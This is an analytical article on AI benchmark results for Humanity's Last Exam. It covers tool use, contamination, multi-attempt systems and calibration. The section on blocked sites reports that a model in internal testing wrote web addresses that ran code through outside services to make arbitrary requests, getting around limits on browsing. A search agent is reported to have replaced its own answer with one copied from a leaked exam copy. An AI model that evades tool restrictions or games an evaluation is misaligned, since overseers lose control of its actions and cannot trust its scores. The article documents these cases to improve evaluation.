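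Grok 4 Heavy's full-set and text-only scores also give a rough idea of how well it did on image questions. A score of 44.4% on 2,500 questions is about 1,110 right answers, and 50.7% of 2,158 text questions is about 1,094. If both scores come from the same run, the model got only about 16 of the 342 image questions right, or 5%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give about the same result. For Kimi K2.5, the same calculation gives about 137 right answers, or 40%, and its text-only score is just 1.6 points above its full-set score, compared with 6.3 points for Grok 4 Heavy. Because the gap varies this much, a full-set score can't be estimated by subtracting a standard amount from a text-only one.

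xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) gives the 50.7% with the words "text-only subset" in one place. Elsewhere on the page, Grok 4 Heavy is simply "the first model to score 50%" on the exam. The press had trouble with the settings too. The day after the launch, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Grok 4 had solved more than 44% of the questions without any external applications such as search engines. xAI's own chart for the full set has the label "with Python and Internet tools".

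Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported scores with and without tools separately. With tools, Google's Gemini scored 26.9% and o3 scored 24.9%, so Grok 4 gained far more from tools than they did. The article also pointed out that xAI's results had not appeared on the exam's leaderboard. The non-profit that runs ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, had checked Grok 4 on questions that xAI could not see, but nobody had done the same for HLE.

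The magazine also reported that bettors on the prediction site Manifold gave Grok 4 a 1% chance of entering the leaderboard within a month at 45% or more. These odds are weak evidence of whether bettors believed xAI, because the threshold was higher than the 44.4% xAI had claimed. The leaderboard also focuses on models without tools, and xAI's own figure for Grok 4 without tools was 25.4%.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the models of early 2026

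Google's Gemini 3 Pro, announced on 18 November 2025, raised the tool-free record by more than any model since the spring. The Independent's *New Google AI posts top marks in ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (2025) reported its score of 37.5% as a new record. That was 12 points above GPT-5, but only six above GPT-5 Pro. It was a record only for models without tools, since Grok 4 Heavy had scored 44.4% with them in July. Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.8% with tools.

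On 11 December OpenAI reported 50.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro with tools, and Google reported 46.4% for a research agent built on Gemini. On 29 December Zoom reported 53.0% for Federated AI. This system combines several models, so its score does not measure any one of them.

Four more systems scored between 51.4% and 55.0% with tools during two weeks in February. At this level, the margin of error is about two points for each score and about 2.8 points for the difference between two scores. Poetiq's lead of 1.9 points over Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore be due to the sample of questions. GPT-5.4 Pro took a clearer lead in March with 58.7%, 3.7 points above Poetiq's 55.0%. The standard GPT-5.4 scored 52.1%, also with tools.

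Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that spends more computing time on each question, scored 48.4% without tools. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives this figure without specifying whether the model used tools, but it must be the tool-free score, since Zoom lists the same model at 53.4% with tools. A week later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%, according to Google figures recorded in the directory There's An AI For That.

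### Why reports of the leader disagreed

In February 2026, published figures for the best score on HLE differed. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026), a paper on a new reasoning test, cited the public leaderboard and put the top score at about 38%. Live Science put it at 48.4% as of 12 February. Texas A&M University's *Don't Panic* (2026), an article about one of the exam's contributors, said the most advanced models had reached around 40% to 50%. Zoom's list had Poetiq at 55.0%.

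A January 2026 article on the University of Sydney website listed the top three scores on the public leaderboard as 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 25.3% for GPT-5 and 24.5% for Grok 4. As Zoom notes, the official leaderboard focuses on models without tools, which excludes most of the higher scores.

The leaderboard was also out of date. By January, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had been available for weeks but were not listed. Zhai and colleagues tested both models for their audit of the answer key and reported scores of 33.4% and 30.0% on the uncorrected text questions. Either model would probably have ranked ahead of GPT-5 if the organisers had added it. Research papers lag further behind, because their figures may be months old by publication.

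Live Science's figure was the best for a model without tools, but Live Science called it the highest score so far. Anthropic and Poetiq had both reported more than 53% with tools in the preceding week. The university's range is harder to compare with other scores because its article does not give the test setting. One of the two models named there, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 34.4% on the organisers' board and 53.1% with tools, both outside the range.

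Models can also get the same score under quite different conditions. Grok 4 Heavy, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have a published score of 44.4%. Grok 4 Heavy used several agents with tools, ChatGPT agent used tools and was scored on the most confident of up to eight attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools. With tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored seven points higher than Grok 4 Heavy, but the website There's An AI For That lists the two in adjacent rows as if they had performed equally well.

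A reader also cannot convert a score without tools into a score with tools, because the benefit from tools varies so much between models. Gemini 3 Deep Think gained 5.0 points with tools, Gemini 3 Pro 8.3 and GPT-5 9.9. For Claude Opus 4.6 the gap is 18.7 points, but the organisers measured the lower score and Anthropic the higher one, so part of the gap may come from differences in the test, such as how long the model is allowed to reason before it answers. Zhai and colleagues got 39.0% from the same model on text questions without tools.

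Developers also have different rules about what a model may find online. OpenAI (2025) said in a footnote to its o3 announcement that a model with web access can sometimes find exact answers, for example in blog posts that quote sample questions. It blocked the sites where it had seen this happen. It also had a second model read each attempt, and counted the attempt as wrong if the first model had used a page whose main purpose was to answer that specific question.

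Most of the attempts that failed this check involved solutions available on several sites unrelated to HLE. Another developer might have counted those answers as right. Zoom marks the systems whose makers mention some kind of filtering, and Grok 4 Heavy and Poetiq's system are among those without a mark. Those two may still have used a filter, and the marks don't show whether any filter worked.

Smaller differences come from the marking and the question set. Phan and colleagues warn that another judge model or prompt could change the result on borderline answers. Deep Research was tested when the exam still had 3,000 questions, and Google published the first Gemini 2.5 Pro score nine days before the organisers settled on the final 2,500. The earlier models' scores changed by at most about a point between the two sets, so the change in questions matters much less than access to tools.

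Zoom said it made the list because of the general confusion. It claimed that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would all give the wrong answer if asked for the best score on the exam. The list itself wrongly dates GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro to 11 December 2025, although OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) appeared on 7 August.

### The forecast of 50% by the end of 2025

In their preprint, Phan and colleagues thought it "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy on HLE" by the end of 2025. They did not say whether the models could use tools, and whether the prediction came true depends on that.

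| Setting | First score above 50% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, with tools | Grok 4 Heavy, 50.7% | 9 July 2025 |
| Full set, with tools | Zoom's Federated AI, 53.0% | 29 December 2025 |
| Full set, no tools | None by March 2026 | – |

The July result is weak evidence that the forecast was correct. It excluded the image questions, on which Grok 4 Heavy seems to have done very badly, and the system scored 44.4% on the whole exam. The result also exceeded 50% by less than the margin of error, which is 2.1 points for 2,158 questions.

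GPT-5.2 Pro scored 50.0% on the full set with tools on 11 December. On 2,500 questions, that rounded score could mean 1,249, 1,250 or 1,251 right answers, and only 1,251 would exceed 50%. Zoom reported 53.0% two days before the forecast's deadline, but this was its own measurement of a combined system, and the forecast was about models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first single model to clearly pass 50% on the full set, five weeks into 2026.

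All the scores in the preprint were achieved without tools, so the most natural reading of the forecast is a tool-free score on the full set. By that standard, the models fell short. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, ended the year at about 38%.

Errors in the answer key do not explain the shortfall. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got no credit on those questions, its overall score of 38.3% means it answered about 45% of the remaining questions correctly (38.3 / 0.846). It scored 48.2% on the text questions in Alibaba's corrected version.

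The forecast nevertheless predicted the pace of improvement well. Six weeks after the deadline, Gemini 3 Deep Think was within two points of 50% without tools. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, had one of the first scores above 50% on a public leaderboard, at about 53% in mid-2026. The forecast also said only that reaching the mark was "plausible", and the models came close enough to justify that. The organisers left the sentence out of the *Nature* article, which appeared after the deadline.

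### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download and run it. The best of these open-weight models came from Chinese companies. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 had roughly matched o1 when the exam was released, but open-weight models then fell behind.

DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 14.0% on the text questions without tools. OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 13.4% at the end of January, so DeepSeek was about four months behind. By the first week of June, a Google model had scored 21.6% on the full set.

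The gap was similar at the end of the year. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025, and Wizwand's *General Knowledge and Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) text-only* lists it at 25.1%, close to the 25.3% for GPT-5, which was almost four months older. GPT-5 also scored 25.3% on the full set, so the listing may mix text-only and full-set scores, but Zhai and colleagues measured a similar 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro already scored about 13 points higher.

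The open models came closer to the closed models when they used tools. On 6 November 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on the text questions in its standard mode and 51.0% in its Heavy mode, four months after Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7%. On 27 January 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored 50.2% on the full set, less than seven weeks after GPT-5.2 Pro scored 50.0%.

No open-weight model on Zoom's list did better than Kimi K2.5 on either set before the end of March. The closest was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 50.4% on the text questions in February. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 8.5 points higher than Kimi K2.5 had.

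Much smaller open models could also do well with tools. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch has about 30 billion weights, few enough to run on a single powerful computer. It scored 32.9% on the text questions in November 2025. MiroMind AI's MiroThinker, with about 8 billion weights, scored 21.5% on the same questions that month, about the same as Perplexity's Deep Research scored on the full set in February.

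## What raised the scores

Most of the rise came from models that answered without tools. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, about 45 points below Gemini 3 Deep Think with tools. If Deep Think is the same model as Gemini 3 Pro with more computing time for each question, 29.5 of those points came from newer models, 10.9 from the extra computing time and 5.0 from tools.

The largest share of the rise includes the effects of better training, longer reasoning in ordinary use, and any exam questions that got into the training data. Developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to separate these effects. The effects of tools and extra computing are easier to measure, because a tester can change one setting and keep the same model.

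### Longer reasoning

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* groups the replies of six reasoning models by length and gives the accuracy for each group. The models are two versions each of Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, plus OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the length doubled, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell.

On the rising part of this curve, each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last. The gain between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens takes about 1,000 extra tokens, while the same gain between 8,192 and 16,384 takes about 8,000.

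The article concludes that a larger reasoning budget is not always best. This may be true, but the chart does not show it, because the models determined the length of their own replies. They tend to write longer replies to harder questions, which they get wrong more often regardless of length.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 fairly hard questions right, using 16,000 tokens on each, and 10 of 100 very hard ones right, using 32,000 on each. Accuracy falls from 40% to 10% as the replies get longer. But if the tester cut off the long replies at 16,000 tokens, the model might get only two of the very hard questions right, and its total number of correct answers would drop from 50 to 42.

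The rising part of the curve has a similar problem. The organisers filtered out questions that earlier models had answered correctly, so the short replies probably include many quick mistakes on questions that only looked easy. Longer reasoning might not have corrected all of those mistakes.

A better test gives a model the same questions with different computing budgets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does this for Fable 5.1, plotting accuracy against cost from low to maximum effort. Comparisons between standard and more expensive versions of a model are rougher, but they also suggest that extra computing helps. Deep Think scored 10.9 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro without tools, and GPT-5 Pro scored about six points higher than GPT-5. The more expensive versions may also combine several lines of reasoning, so longer reasoning may not explain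 the whole gain.

Token budgets have grown far beyond the lengths in the *Nature* chart. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with tools in February 2026, it allowed up to three million tokens per question, including the web pages the model read. The model summarised its earlier work every 50,000 tokens to make room for more.

### Search and code

A model with a search tool sends a query, receives a list of links with short extracts, opens some of the pages, and reasons about what it has read. It then searches again or answers. With a code tool, it can also write and run programs, which helps with long calculations.

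The table shows models whose developers reported scores on the full set both with and without tools. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from an online summary of Anthropic's results. The last column is the gain from tools divided by the share of questions the model missed without them.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
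| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | 53.4% | 5.0 | 10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |

Grok 4 gained the most points, but it had the most room to improve. Mythos Preview gained just as much relative to the number of questions it had missed, so these results don't clearly show that tools help stronger models less. The developers used different tools and different safeguards against copied answers, which could explain some of the variation.

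These scores combine search and code, so they do not show how much each contributed. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of search separately on 149 medical questions from the exam. It tested Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's small model trained for online research. The general model it is based on got 19 questions right. Tongyi DeepResearch got 23 right with search switched off and 37 with it on. Search added 14 right answers, or 9.4 percentage points, while the specialised training added four. Search may help less in mathematics, where there is often no fact to look up.

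The choice of search provider may also affect scores. In August 2026 OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many AI models, tested Claude Opus 5 on samples of the text questions with three search providers. According to OpenRouter's *HLE* (2026), scores ranged from 60.1% to 77.4%, depending on the provider and the number of search rounds allowed. The model saw only extracts from search results and could not open full pages or run code.

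More searching did not reliably help. With Perplexity as the provider, Opus 5 scored 75.3% with one round of searching, 71.7% with up to five rounds and 77.4% with up to 25. The average cost per question rose from $0.16 with one round to $0.46 with up to 25. Each score comes from fewer than 100 questions and has a margin of error of about nine points, so the differences could be due to chance. OpenRouter did not publish a run without search, so the test does not show how much the first round added.

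One of OpenRouter's examples is the question about the small bone in a hummingbird's tail. Claude Opus 4.8 made one search and found a source that described the anatomy but did not give the number of tendons, which was what the question asked for. The model guessed three, with 45% confidence.

### Combining several attempts

A developer can also run a model several times on each question and use the most common answer, the one a model picks after comparing them, or the one with the highest stated confidence. The last method raised the score of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent by 2.8 points. The cost rises with the number of attempts.

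Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ReThinker*, describe a more elaborate system, mostly the work of researchers at the Chinese technology company Huawei. They tested it on two other benchmarks as well, but HLE was their main target. It can run on different models and works as follows:

1. Five copies of a model work on the question separately. Each can search the web, read pages and run Python code, taking up to 50 steps in a round.
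2. Each copy gives an answer. In the next round it receives only the question and that answer, and tries again.
3. The system summarises each copy's full working as the main reasoning steps, the answer and the points that need improvement. A "critic" stage reworks the problem from this summary, again in several rounds.
4. A "selector" stage compares the five resulting answers and picks one. If the model seems unsure, the selector chooses again after seeing its earlier choices. The system measures uncertainty by how improbable the model found the words of its own explanation. It also changes the order of the answers between rounds, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.
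5. If the selector has picked different answers in different rounds, it makes a final choice among them.

ReThinker, using Gemini 3 Pro, scored 52.2% on the 2,158 text questions. The results also show how often the selector chose a correct answer when one was available.

| Right answers among the five | Questions | Selector picked a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 831 | – |
| 1 | 174 | 52 (30%) |
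| 2 | 155 | 106 (68%) |
| 3 | 164 | 144 (88%) |
| 4 | 291 | 281 (97%) |
| 5 | 543 | 543 (100%) |

Picking one of the five answers at random would have scored 45.0% on average, so the selector added about seven points. A perfect selector would have scored 61.5%, the share of questions with at least one right answer. When only one of the five was right, the selector usually missed it, so it worked rather like a majority vote.

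More attempts would probably bring diminishing returns, because the five copies tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. If their results had been independent, with a 45% chance of success each, the share of questions with at least one right answer would have been

1 − 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.95

or 95%, far above the actual 61.5%. All five copies failed on 831 questions, some of which probably have wrong official answers.

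Tang and colleagues report that ReThinker scored almost 14 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro "with tools", which they list at 38.3%. But 38.3% matches the organisers' score for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. Google reported 45.8% with tools, which would reduce the gain to about six points. A random pick from ReThinker's five answers scored 45.0%, close to Google's result. This suggests that most of ReThinker's gain over an ordinary run with tools came from choosing among several answers, though the comparison is rough because Google used the full question set and different tools.

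The choice of model affected the score more than any single stage did. With Huawei's own model, OpenPangu-72B, the same system scored 33.1%, 19 points lower than with Gemini.

The team also tested each stage separately, using OpenPangu on 500 questions. At least one of the five answers was right on 38.0% of the questions after the first round, 39.4% after the copies tried again, and 43.2% after the critic stage. The selector's first choice was right on 28.2%, and the full selection procedure raised this to 30.6%, or 12 more questions.

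ReThinker's results do not include a price per question. With five copies, the system makes at least five solving runs and five critic runs before it starts choosing, so it must cost several times as much as a single answer. The critic runs are cheaper because they use tools less than a third as often as the solving runs.

### Exam questions in training data

The exam's questions and answers have been public since January 2025, so a later model may have seen them in training. The *Nature* article lists models released after the exam separately for this reason. Users must request access to the official copy on Hugging Face, which contains a "canary string", a unique piece of text that developers can search for to remove the exam from their training data.

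These protections are easy to defeat, even by accident. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that other users had uploaded public copies of the exam, some without the canary string. A developer who filtered training data by that string would have missed the copies that lacked it.

A model that had memorised the published answers should also reproduce the wrong ones, so Zhai and colleagues' corrections to the answer key provide an indirect check for memorisation. On the questions they repaired, all seven models they tested matched the corrected version far more often than the original. This is good evidence that those models had not memorised most of the key, though they may have memorised some of the answers.

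Comparing scores on the public and private questions would be a more direct test, because the private questions should not appear in training data or search results. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so we don't know how much training contamination contributed to the rise in scores.

Other tests show that models can learn much of what a benchmark asks for without searching. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which researchers gave models BrowseComp, a test designed to require web browsing, without any tools. One model, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5% of the questions. It may have learned the relevant facts from ordinary web pages or seen the test itself, and the score alone does not show which.

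### Answers found during a search

A model with web access can also find the exam's answers while taking it. Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested this in May and June 2025 with three of Perplexity's search agents. They recorded every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any link led to a copy of the exam on Hugging Face.

| Agent | Questions completed | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
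| Sonar Pro | 2,500 | 84 | 3.36% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 2,497 | 86 | 3.44% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 2,379 | 80 | 3.36% |

In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the exam, and gave that one instead. Its accuracy was about 20 points higher on flagged questions than on the others, and Sonar Pro's was more than 10 points higher. The flagged questions may have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

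If that means percentage points, the effect on the whole exam is small:

0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5

or half a point. This is enough to change the order of two closely ranked models, but it explains very little of a rise of more than 40 points. The method could only detect copies on Hugging Face with "hle" in their web address, so the true effect may have been larger.

Han and colleagues also found that Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high with search as without it. Blocking Hugging Face lowered the score only slightly. Limiting the search to pages dated before the exam's release lowered it more, but it stayed well above the score without search.

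These results suggest that most of the benefit from search did not come from copies of the exam. Pages published after the release did help, which could include discussions of the questions as well as new research. But the date filter relied on information from each page, so some later pages may have got through.

The researchers also tried search tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never returned a Hugging Face link. They thought those tools might not be able to read the site's dataset previews. The 3% rate therefore does not necessarily apply to every developer's scores.

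Wang and colleagues also looked for leaks on other websites. They distinguished between a suspicious link in the search results, a page containing the question, and a page containing both the question and its answer. On the 149 medical questions, Tongyi DeepResearch received suspicious links for 72 but found a page with the answer for only three, all of which it answered correctly.

They report that contamination raised the score by up to four points, the difference between 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 without a suspicious link. The comparison assumes that the two groups were equally hard, and a gap this size could easily be due to chance. A suspicious link also does not mean the agent saw anything useful, since it could be any of various pages on Hugging Face, GitHub or an exam revision site. Three questions had exposed answers, and even if the agent would otherwise have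 failed all three, those leaks added only two points.

Leaks may become more common as the exam ages. On MedMCQA, an older set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the same agent found the answer online for about 24% of the questions. Wang and colleagues also gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test, and it visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of them. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could already answer most of the leaked questions.

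### What developers block

Developers do not all block the same sites. OpenAI has blocked sites where it had seen its models find exact answers. Anthropic blocks sources known to discuss HLE, both in search results and when the model opens a page, and publishes the exact list with its results. Han and colleagues blocked all of Hugging Face in their experiment, but they recommend combining several kinds of filter because copies can appear anywhere.

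Anthropic also checks for leaked answers that get past the list. For Claude Opus 4.6, another Claude model read every transcript and flagged those in which Opus 4.6 seemed to have found an answer on a page about the exam. People then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. This may slightly understate a model's ability, since it could have solved some of those questions without the leak.

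By September 2026 Anthropic had also restricted which pages a model could open. It had found in internal testing that a model could write web addresses that ran code through outside services, and so could make any web request. During the exam, Claude Fable 5.1 could therefore open only addresses that had already appeared in its search results or elsewhere in the conversation.

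## How confident models are when they are wrong

A model that scores 25% on HLE would be more useful if its stated confidence showed which answers to trust. The organisers therefore publish a calibration error beside each score, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The error was 89% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-5. The models are clearly overconfident, but a falling error does not show that they have become better at recognising their mistakes.

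### How the organisers calculate the error

A well-calibrated model is right on half of the answers to which it gives 50% confidence, and on nine-tenths of those to which it gives 90%. To see how far a model is from this, the organisers group its answers by stated confidence and compare the share correct in each group with the group's mean confidence. They square the gaps, average them with larger groups counting for more, and take the square root:

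error = √[Σ (nᵢ / n) × (aᵢ − cᵢ)²]

Here n is the total number of answers, nᵢ is the number in group i, aᵢ is the share of the group's answers that are correct, and cᵢ is the group's mean stated confidence.

Suppose a model gives 80 answers at 90% confidence and gets 8 right, and 20 answers at 30% confidence and gets 6 right. The first group is right 10% of the time, a gap of 80 points. The second is right 30% of the time, so it has no gap. The error is

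√[0.8 × 0.80² + 0.2 × 0²] ≈ 0.72

or about 72%.

The result depends on how the answers are grouped. Phan and colleagues use code from a 2022 paper that Hendrycks co-wrote, with its default settings. His earlier paper, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), gives the same kind of formula and puts about 100 answers in each group, whatever range of confidence they cover. If the exam's code does the same, all 100 answers in the example would fall into one group, with a mean confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 14%, and the error would be 64%. The full exam has enough answers for about 25 groups, so this problem is much smaller there.

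Even a perfectly calibrated model would not have a measured calibration error of zero. In a group of 100 answers at 50% confidence, the number correct typically differs from 50 by about five through chance alone. An error of 4% or 5% is therefore about the lowest a model is likely to get.

### The published figures

The first eight rows of the table come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and the rest come from the organisers' leaderboard as of December 2026. The names GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 again come from AgentWiki and are less certain.

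| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy plus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% | 93% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 8.5% | 73% | 82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
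| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| First place, December 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |
| Second place | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
| Third place | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |

The last column is a rough guide to the model's mean stated confidence. By the formula, the error can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence can't be higher than accuracy plus the error. It can be lower if the gap varies a lot between groups.

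*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the actual mean confidence of four OpenAI models, which can be compared with the sum of each model's accuracy and calibration error. Mean confidence was 93% for o1 (the sum is 91%), 96% for o3-mini (93%), 77% for o4-mini (75%) and 55% for o3 (54%).

All four sums are close to the real averages but slightly too low, which should be impossible under the formula. With a mean confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8%, o1 should have an error of at least 85%, but the published figure is 83%. The code may leave one group out of the total. Dropping one of 25 equal groups would multiply the error by √0.96, reducing it from 85% to 83%. A discrepancy this small hardly affects comparisons between models.

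In the preprint, Phan and colleagues report errors above 70% "across all models". The *Nature* article has "most models", which is more accurate, since GPT-5 is at 50% in the article's own table. In Phan and colleagues' leaderboard of August 2025, 26 of the 33 entries had errors above 70%. By December 2026 no entry with an accuracy above 22% had a published error higher than 67%. (Sonnet 5.5, in fourth place, is one of two entries with no published error.)

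### Lower error without better self-knowledge

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question. If it gets 3% right, its calibration error is 87%. At 25% accuracy the error falls to 65%, and at 50% accuracy to 40%. The stated confidence still doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for both.

Between GPT-4o and the leader of December 2026, calibration error fell by 50 points while accuracy rose by 52. This is consistent with models answering more questions correctly while staying about as confident as before. A model that stated 94% confidence on every question would have the same 39% error as the leader. The leader may vary its confidence sensibly from question to question, but the calibration error alone can't show whether it does.

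GPT-5 was only 3.7 points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its calibration error was 22 points lower. If Gemini had matched GPT-5's accuracy with the same confidence as before, its error would have fallen only to about 68%. Most of the difference must therefore come from GPT-5's lower stated confidence, which averaged around 75%, compared with 94% for Gemini. This made GPT-5 less misleading to a user who took its figures literally. But an equally accurate model that stated 75% on every question would also have had an error of 50%, so GPT-5 was not necessarily better at identifying its own mistakes.

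The same applies to the models in second and third place in December 2026, which have almost equal accuracy but calibration errors of 20% and 51%. The second-place model states much lower confidence in its answers. It may also be better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, but a model with the same accuracy could get the same 20% error by stating about 67% confidence in every answer.

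An easy test can reverse the ranking. Han and colleagues also gave the OpenAI models GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that all of them nearly always solved. On these, o1 stated 100% confidence on average, got 96.4% right and had a calibration error of 4%. Its near-certainty, which made it poorly calibrated on HLE, closely matched its accuracy here. o3 stated 84% confidence on average, got 96.7% right and had a calibration error of 24%.

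Confidence did fall somewhat on the harder benchmark. Mean confidence dropped from 84% on GSM8K to 55% on HLE for o3, and from 100% to 93% for o1. Han and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the models were not completely uncalibrated.

They also compared each model with a random baseline, which kept the model's answers but replaced its confidence figures with random numbers between 0 and 100.

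| Model | Error with its own confidence | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini (text only) | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 83% | 45% |

Three of the models did far worse than random confidence figures would have, because random figures average 50%, which is much closer to these models' low accuracy than 77% or 96% is. Han and colleagues concluded that o3 was not significantly better than random. Its confidence figures were spread almost evenly from low to high, and a chart showed no strong link between its confidence and its accuracy.

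The baseline for o3 may be a little low. For evenly spread random confidence and an accuracy of a, the formula gives

√[1/12 + (0.5 − a)²]

which is about 41% at o3's accuracy of 20.3%. Against that figure, o3 did somewhat better than random. The test also becomes harder as accuracy approaches 50%. For the two leading models of December 2026, random confidence would give an error of about 29%. The second-placed model, at 20%, beats this, and the leader, at 39%, does not.

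### What else moves the number

The judge model's rule of recording a missing confidence figure as 100% treats it as complete certainty. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and states 40% confidence, which gives an error of 30%. If it leaves out the figure in one reply out of ten, and is right equally often in those replies, the error rises to

√[0.9 × 0.30² + 0.1 × 0.90²] ≈ 0.40

or 40%. The organisers have not published how often figures are missing, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could matter for models that often run out of tokens before they finish a reply.

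The UK AI Security Institute's software for running the exam applies the same rule. Until December 2025, it also handled confidence incorrectly when a tester ran each question several times, so calibration figures from those earlier repeated runs may be unreliable.

The wording of the prompt also affected o3's error on GSM8K, which fell from 24% to 9% when Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as their answer. o3 stopped giving confidence figures below 50%, although it still didn't explain them. The other models' errors did not change. Han and colleagues did not report the same experiment on HLE, where higher confidence would probably have made o3's error worse.

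Wrong official answers make justified confidence look like overconfidence. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong, a model that solved every question and was rightly certain each time would score 84.6% and have a calibration error of about 15%. This hardly matters for weak models, but it will account for more of the apparent overconfidence as models improve. Counting only the questions with correct official answers, and assuming no credit on the rest, GPT-4o's accuracy would be 3.2% instead of 2.7%. The accuracy of the leading model in December 2026 would rise from 54.8% to about 65%, and its calibration error would fall from 39% to around 29%.

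Question selection had the largest effect on the earliest results. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might answer 100 exact-match questions with 70% confidence and get 70 right. Contributors would drop those 70 and submit the other 30. If the model gave the same answers when the organisers scored it, it would be 70% confident and always wrong, a calibration error of 70%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 were all used to filter the questions, so the filtering caused part of their calibration errors.

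The filter is unlikely to explain most of their overconfidence, though. A calibrated model that was 93% sure of every answer, as o1 was on average, would be wrong about 7% of the time, but about 19% of contributors' attempts (13,000 of 70,000) got past every model in the filter. This comparison is rough, because contributors kept revising their questions and not every early question went to the full o1. Better evidence comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, which were not in the filter and still had calibration errors of 72% and 75%. The filter still affects such models indirectly to some extent, because new models tend to make the same mistakes as old ones.

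On the leaderboard, Phan and colleagues call early calibration errors above 80%, combined with accuracy below 10%, strong evidence of confabulation, meaning that the models made up answers. The evidence for overconfidence is strong, since the early models could have reported low confidence in their guesses but rarely did. The evidence for confabulation is weaker, because the instructions required an answer to every question and a model with no idea had little choice but to guess.

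### Whether confidence picks out the right answers

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a better measure of self-knowledge. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model scores 0.5 if its confidence carries no information and 1 if its right answers always have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Raising or lowering every confidence figure by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC.

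Wizwand's *Confidence Calibration on HLE (test)*, an online table of research results, lists an AUROC of 0.614 for stated confidence in January 2026. This suggests that confidence is a weak signal of correctness. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the right one would have the higher confidence about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The table does not name the model, so the figure is only a rough indication.

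The same table shows that calibration error has little to do with how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It uses a version of the error that averages the plain gaps instead of their squares. A correction method called HTC cut that error from 65.6% to 3.1%, making the confidence figures far more realistic on average, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644.

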